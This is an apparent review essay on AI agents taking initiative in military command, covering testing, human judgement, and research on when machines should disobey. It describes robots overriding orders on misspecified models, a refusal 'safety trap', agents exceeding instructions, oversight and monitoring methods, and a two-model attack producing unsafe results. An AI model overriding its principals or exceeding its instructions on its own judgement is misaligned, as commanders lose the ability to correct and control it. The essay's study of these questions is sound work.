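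Small errors add up over a long task. If each of 50 steps has a 98 per cent chance of preserving what the commander meant, and nothing later corrects a mistake, the chance that his meaning survives all of them is

0.98⁵⁰ = 36 per cent.

A real agent may do better because it checks its results, but it can check them only against its own version of the goal, which may already be wrong.

In an example from *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026), a planning agent divides its work among others that handle supply, strikes and intelligence collection. Each produces a sound plan, but the plans assume different positions for the same units. Staff officers would probably have noticed the mismatch when they talked to one another.

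In another of their examples, an agent reorders a campaign's priorities. The new list would look the same whether the agent had responded correctly to new intelligence or misread the commander's intent, so the commander can't tell initiative from error by looking at it.

### Whose judgement explains the outcome?

Davidovic argues that armies can't keep effective human judgement over the parts of the "kill chain" (the steps from finding a target to striking it) where language-model agents gather and combine information. Such an agent takes the initiative by choosing when to look for more evidence and when to ask a person. It also interprets reports and orders, breaks the goal into parts, and changes the plan based on what it has stored from earlier events, so it largely determines what happens next.

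Davidovic's test is whether human judgement is a real part of the explanation of an outcome. Suppose a police officer tells a prosecutor that the accused owned the kind of gun used in the crime, but leaves out a video that supports his alibi. The prosecutor brings the charge, but the police officer's selection explains why an innocent man is in court. In her view, a military officer who approves a strike based on an AI agent's selection is in the same position as the prosecutor.

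She argues against the reply that people test agents beforehand, because the agent's later planning puts too much distance between those tests and the outcome. People could also supervise the agent, but she doubts that anyone could follow it in real time without another AI system.

The argument is persuasive about responsibility but weaker about the quality of decisions. Commanders have always relied on staff officers to choose what information reaches them, and mission command deliberately gives subordinates more initiative. But an inquiry can question a staff officer about what he selected, whereas an AI agent might leave nobody to question, even if it selects evidence better than a tired captain does.

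Davidovic's case is also conceptual, and she ran no experiment. She models her main example on Lattice, a command software system, but finds no public evidence that Lattice has a language-model agent at its centre. She considers a ban on such agents unrealistic and instead recommends better testing, some controls that no language model interprets, and limits on how far human judgement may be from the outcome.

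### Meaningful human command

Many scholars have called for "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons, which usually means a person can watch the system and step in. That requires a working communications link, which an enemy can jam. Some researchers therefore want people to command such machines without controlling them continuously.

In an early proposal, a 2023 chapter also called *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher Kate Devitt suggests that officers agree an "advance control directive" before an operation, when they have time to think. She borrows the idea from medicine, where patients record in advance what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. Officers would first study the AI system in simulation, slowed down for fast systems such as cyber defences and speeded up for slow ones such as undersea patrols. Devitt offers this only as a method to develop. It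 should help with situations that officers can foresee, but subordinates mostly depart from orders when something unforeseen happens.

The 2026 *Meaningful Human Command*, by Hepworth and colleagues, applies mission command to machines more directly. The commander gives the machine a purpose and limits, and it chooses the method. An assessment by Bunker in 2020 had doubted that most principles of mission command fully applied to machines, and the newer paper revises it:

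| Principle | Bunker in 2020 | Hepworth and colleagues in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in both directions | Doesn't apply | Still doesn't apply |
| Accepting risk | Applies | Still applies |
| Mission orders | Apply in part | Apply fully |
| The commander's intent | Applies in part | Applies fully |
| Disciplined initiative | Applies in part | Applies inside limits the commander sets |
| Shared understanding | Applies in part | Applies if the machine has a working model of the mission |

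The revised answers rest on a story about a fictional vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to surgery. The commander chooses a partly covered route and puts concealment ahead of speed. He tells the vehicle to notify him, with a recommendation, if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. When its wheels raise too much dust, the vehicle slows down, adding 2 to 3 per cent to the journey, and reports the change. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only workable detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle's message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour and keeps reporting. The commander approves when he hears about it.

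A human driver who did this would satisfy the German rule, since the track is blocked, he can't reach his commander in time, and the detour serves the purpose. But the order is ambiguous. The 5 per cent limit might only require a report, or it might reserve the decision for the commander, in which case the vehicle should have waited. A better order would specify what to do if nobody answers, for example "if you can't reach me within two minutes, take the quickest covered route".

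Hepworth and colleagues wrote the vehicle's behaviour themselves, so the story shows what a machine would have to do but not that any machine does it. They also gave the vehicle an easy case, with one casualty, a numerical limit, and no other unit relying on it to stay on the track. If the detour crossed ground that a neighbouring battalion was about to shell, and the vehicle had lost its link before that plan arrived, it would face the risk of desynchronisation that makes deviation hard for people.

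### Testing an agent's initiative

In June 2026 the U.S. Department of War launched Agent Network, which will use AI agents to scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. The department promised rigorous testing. Richard and colleagues examined whether existing methods could test such agents rigorously. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identified eight assumptions behind them. They conclude that agents weaken all eight.

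Testers can't always assume that trying one case from each group of similar cases is enough. An agent might move a maintenance unit between two support areas, or it might move the unit that screens the main attack an hour before the attack begins. Both actions reassign one unit, but testing the harmless one reveals nothing about the other.

Testers also assume that a system stays the same until somebody changes it. Suppose an agent completes 300 test missions without misreading the commander's intent. If the missions are independent and typical of real ones, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 1 per cent. But an agent that stores what happened on each mission may behave differently by the time it reaches the front, even though nobody has updated its software.

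Test results for single agents may not hold for teams of agents either. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe results 43 per cent of the time by combining two models, although each model alone complied less than 3 per cent of the time. The experiment did not involve a command system, but it shows that combining models that are safe on their own can produce unsafe results.

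Richard and colleagues think testers can still support narrower claims. They could approve an agent for one role under stated conditions, inspect every step it takes as well as the result, and measure how much its behaviour varies between identical runs. Once the agent is in service, they could keep a frozen copy of the approved version, give it some of the live information the deployed agent receives, and check whether the two behave differently.

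Separate software can also block forbidden actions before the agent carries them out. This helps prevent reckless initiative, but it can't produce disciplined initiative. A program that blocked every move past the 70 Easting would have stopped McMaster in front of the Iraqi reserve.

The review shows what the published methods assume. Richard and colleagues tested no agents themselves and mostly inferred the strain on these methods from how agents work. Classified programmes may already have filled some of the gaps. The review also leaves testing human supervision to later research.

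Armies could measure initiative more directly by giving AI agents the same surprises that company commanders faced in Shattuck and Woods's study. Testers would need to repeat each case many times, because the same agent may respond differently each time, and include cases where the right answer is to keep to the orders. The human officers misread their commander's intent so often that an agent could make many mistakes and still compare well.

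### When disobedience pays

Before language models could take orders in plain words, researchers studied mathematically when a machine should disobey. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who knows what he wants but sometimes gives a poor order, and a robot that has to infer his goals from his orders.

Each possible action has features, such as speed and concealment, and the person gives each feature a weight. An action's value is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. The person tends to order the better actions, with

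probability of ordering an action ∝ exp(value ÷ β),

where β measures how erratic he is. If one route is worth 10 and the only other is worth 8, a person with a β of 2 orders the better one about 73 per cent of the time. As β approaches zero he always orders the best action, and as it grows his orders become random.

The robot estimates the weights from past orders, then takes the action that scores best. Milli and colleagues measured its "autonomy advantage", the average value of what it does minus the average value of what the person ordered. If the robot's model is correct and it makes the best use of the evidence, the advantage is never negative. Simple obedience is best only if the person never makes a mistake. If the person is more erratic, the advantage can eventually be larger, but the robot learns more slowly because his orders are poorer evidence of what he wants.

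The result changes when the model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose a commander orders a slow, exposed route because the faster, better covered one passes a field hospital. If the robot's model includes only speed and concealment, and assumes he wants both, the order looks like a mistake. The robot takes the other route and draws fire towards the hospital. In simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that simply obeyed. Adding irrelevant features did less harm, because those robots obeyed more and still did better than robots that simply obeyed.

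As a safeguard, Milli and colleagues had the robot obey its first ten orders while it checked how well its model explained them. If the model explained them badly, the robot kept obeying. They concluded that designers should aim for machines that decide intelligently when to obey, but that for now such machines should err towards obedience.

This model supports the counterfactual test in principle, since a subordinate who correctly infers his commander's goals can do better than one who follows orders literally. It also makes the test's weakness precise, which is that the subordinate may not know what his superior knows. But the robot in the model disobeys because the person has chosen badly, while an officer usually deviates because he has seen something his commander hasn't. The model also leaves out neighbouring units, which an officer's deviation can surprise.

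*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) comes closer to the officer's situation. It models a leader and a follower who resemble a blind person and a guide dog. The leader proposes an action, and the follower, which can see hazards the leader can't, obeys or refuses. If it refuses, nothing changes and the leader proposes something else. Hornig and Mirsky show that if a safe path to the goal exists and both play as well as possible, the leader reaches the goal unharmed.

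If no such path exists, the pair may be in a "safety trap", where the follower keeps preventing harm and the leader never arrives. In battle almost every useful action carries some danger, and an evacuation vehicle that refused every dangerous route would leave the wounded soldier where he was. The result also assumes that the follower recognises harm perfectly and that the surroundings don't change.

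Other research examines when a machine should defer to people. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) treats human behaviour as the machine's main evidence of what people want. On that view, a commander who calls a vehicle back gives it new information about his intent, and therefore a reason to comply. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) proposes that a machine's freedom to disobey should depend on its level of autonomy. For example, a grammar checker may be free to correct a spelling without asking, but that freedom does not extend to rewriting the letter.

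### Delegating triage decisions

A machine might model its commander better if researchers first measured the commander's priorities. The American research agency DARPA has a programme called In the Moment that tries to do this for triage, the choice of which casualties to treat first. Two good medics may disagree about that choice, for instance because one is more willing to take risks.

DARPA (2022) planned 24 months of work on small units for its In the Moment (ITM) programme, followed by 18 months on mass-casualty events. DARPA (2023) assigned some teams to measure the attributes that guide human decisions. Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research would build algorithms to match those attributes, and CACI would run the evaluation. Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, treats trust as a person's willingness to delegate, so the programme's main question is whether people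 delegate more decisions to an algorithm that shares their priorities.

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) shows how researchers can test whether a language model decides as a particular person would. The model reads about a medical emergency and chooses from a list of responses, each of which reflects a high or low level of an attribute such as risk aversion. It succeeds if it picks the response that fits that person. This is much easier than taking initiative on a battlefield, because the options are already written and most scenarios vary one attribute at a time.

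Results are still limited. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* reports better alignment and higher trust ratings in the first phase, but Kitware built the algorithms. British military medics took part in trials in October 2025 and learned only afterwards that they had dealt with AI. Hiding this was sensible, since their opinions about AI could have affected whom they trusted. Researchers were still analysing the results when UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions* described the trials in April 2026. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes the company's second-phase work as an extension to cyber security.

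Even a clear success would show only that people delegate more to a system that resembles them. A reckless medic might trust a reckless algorithm, and automation bias could then keep him from noticing its mistakes. Triage also involves setting priorities within a task, so a system might rank casualties as its commander would and still not recognise that it should stop treating them and move the aid post.

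### American policy and OpenAI's Model Spec

The main American policy on human judgement over force is the 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The policy therefore doesn't require a person to approve every strike. A commander can exercise judgement earlier, when deciding where, when and against what to use the weapon.

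An international draft from December 2025 uses similar language, calling for "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Neither phrase specifies how far an agent may depart from its orders. The United States also wants to use agents more widely. Davidovic quotes a January 2026 Pentagon strategy for using them in battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". An agent that finds and ranks targets for a person to approve is not an autonomous weapon under the directive's definition, although it may have more influence on the strike than the person does.

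Civilian developers also have to decide what a machine should do when its instructions don't cover a situation. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, 2026) revised the company's public description of how its models should behave. Under the October version, models should serve human intent where instructions run out, and instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of what people want. Mission command treats an assigned task in much the same way.

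OpenAI also sets firm boundaries of its own, so a model in effect has two superiors. A commander using an agent built on such a model would need to learn the company's boundaries before the operation. The Model Spec describes intended behaviour, but in practice OpenAI's agents have sometimes interpreted routine instructions too broadly.

### How far the comparison with officers holds

An agent can already match an officer in some of the skills that deviation requires. Kott and Alberts expected machines to adjust plans faster than people and reverse earlier decisions more readily, but to miss clever deceptions and unusual solutions. Language models have since become far more flexible, so these predictions are a poor guide to current limits. Armies need results from realistic exercises for each kind of surprise, because an agent that calculates a detour well may still misjudge why an enemy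 has left a bridge open.

A commander can gain confidence in a machine, but Hepworth and colleagues accept that the machine doesn't trust the commander in return. Because it has no career to protect, it doesn't need that trust to depart from orders, which removes one obstacle to initiative. But fear of dismissal also restrains reckless officers, and machines lack that fear, so designers have to restrain them with limits and training instead.

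Soldiers may also trust a machine for the wrong reasons. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in its algorithm. The soldiers could easily mistake this for loyalty and start treating the vehicle like the platoon's dog.

Officers who have trained together can often guess what one another would do. A commander can get to know an agent through exercises too, but what he learns may go out of date as its memory changes. Copies of one model share all their training, which should make them easier to coordinate but also means that one misunderstanding can affect every company at once. If ten human officers read an ambiguous intent, some will probably get it right, while ten copies of the same agent may all leave their positions for the same bad reason.

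The comparison fails most clearly on accountability. Hepworth and colleagues want the military unit as a whole, with its people, machines and controls, to answer for what happens. But a court-martial can't try a unit, and punishing a vehicle would achieve nothing. The American rule adapts fairly easily, because the commander already answers for his subordinates. The rule in *Truppenführung* doesn't, because it made the subordinate solely responsible, and a machine can't take on that responsibility. To apply such a rule to AI agents, an army would have to name a responsible officer before the operation and let him set the limits on what the agent may change.
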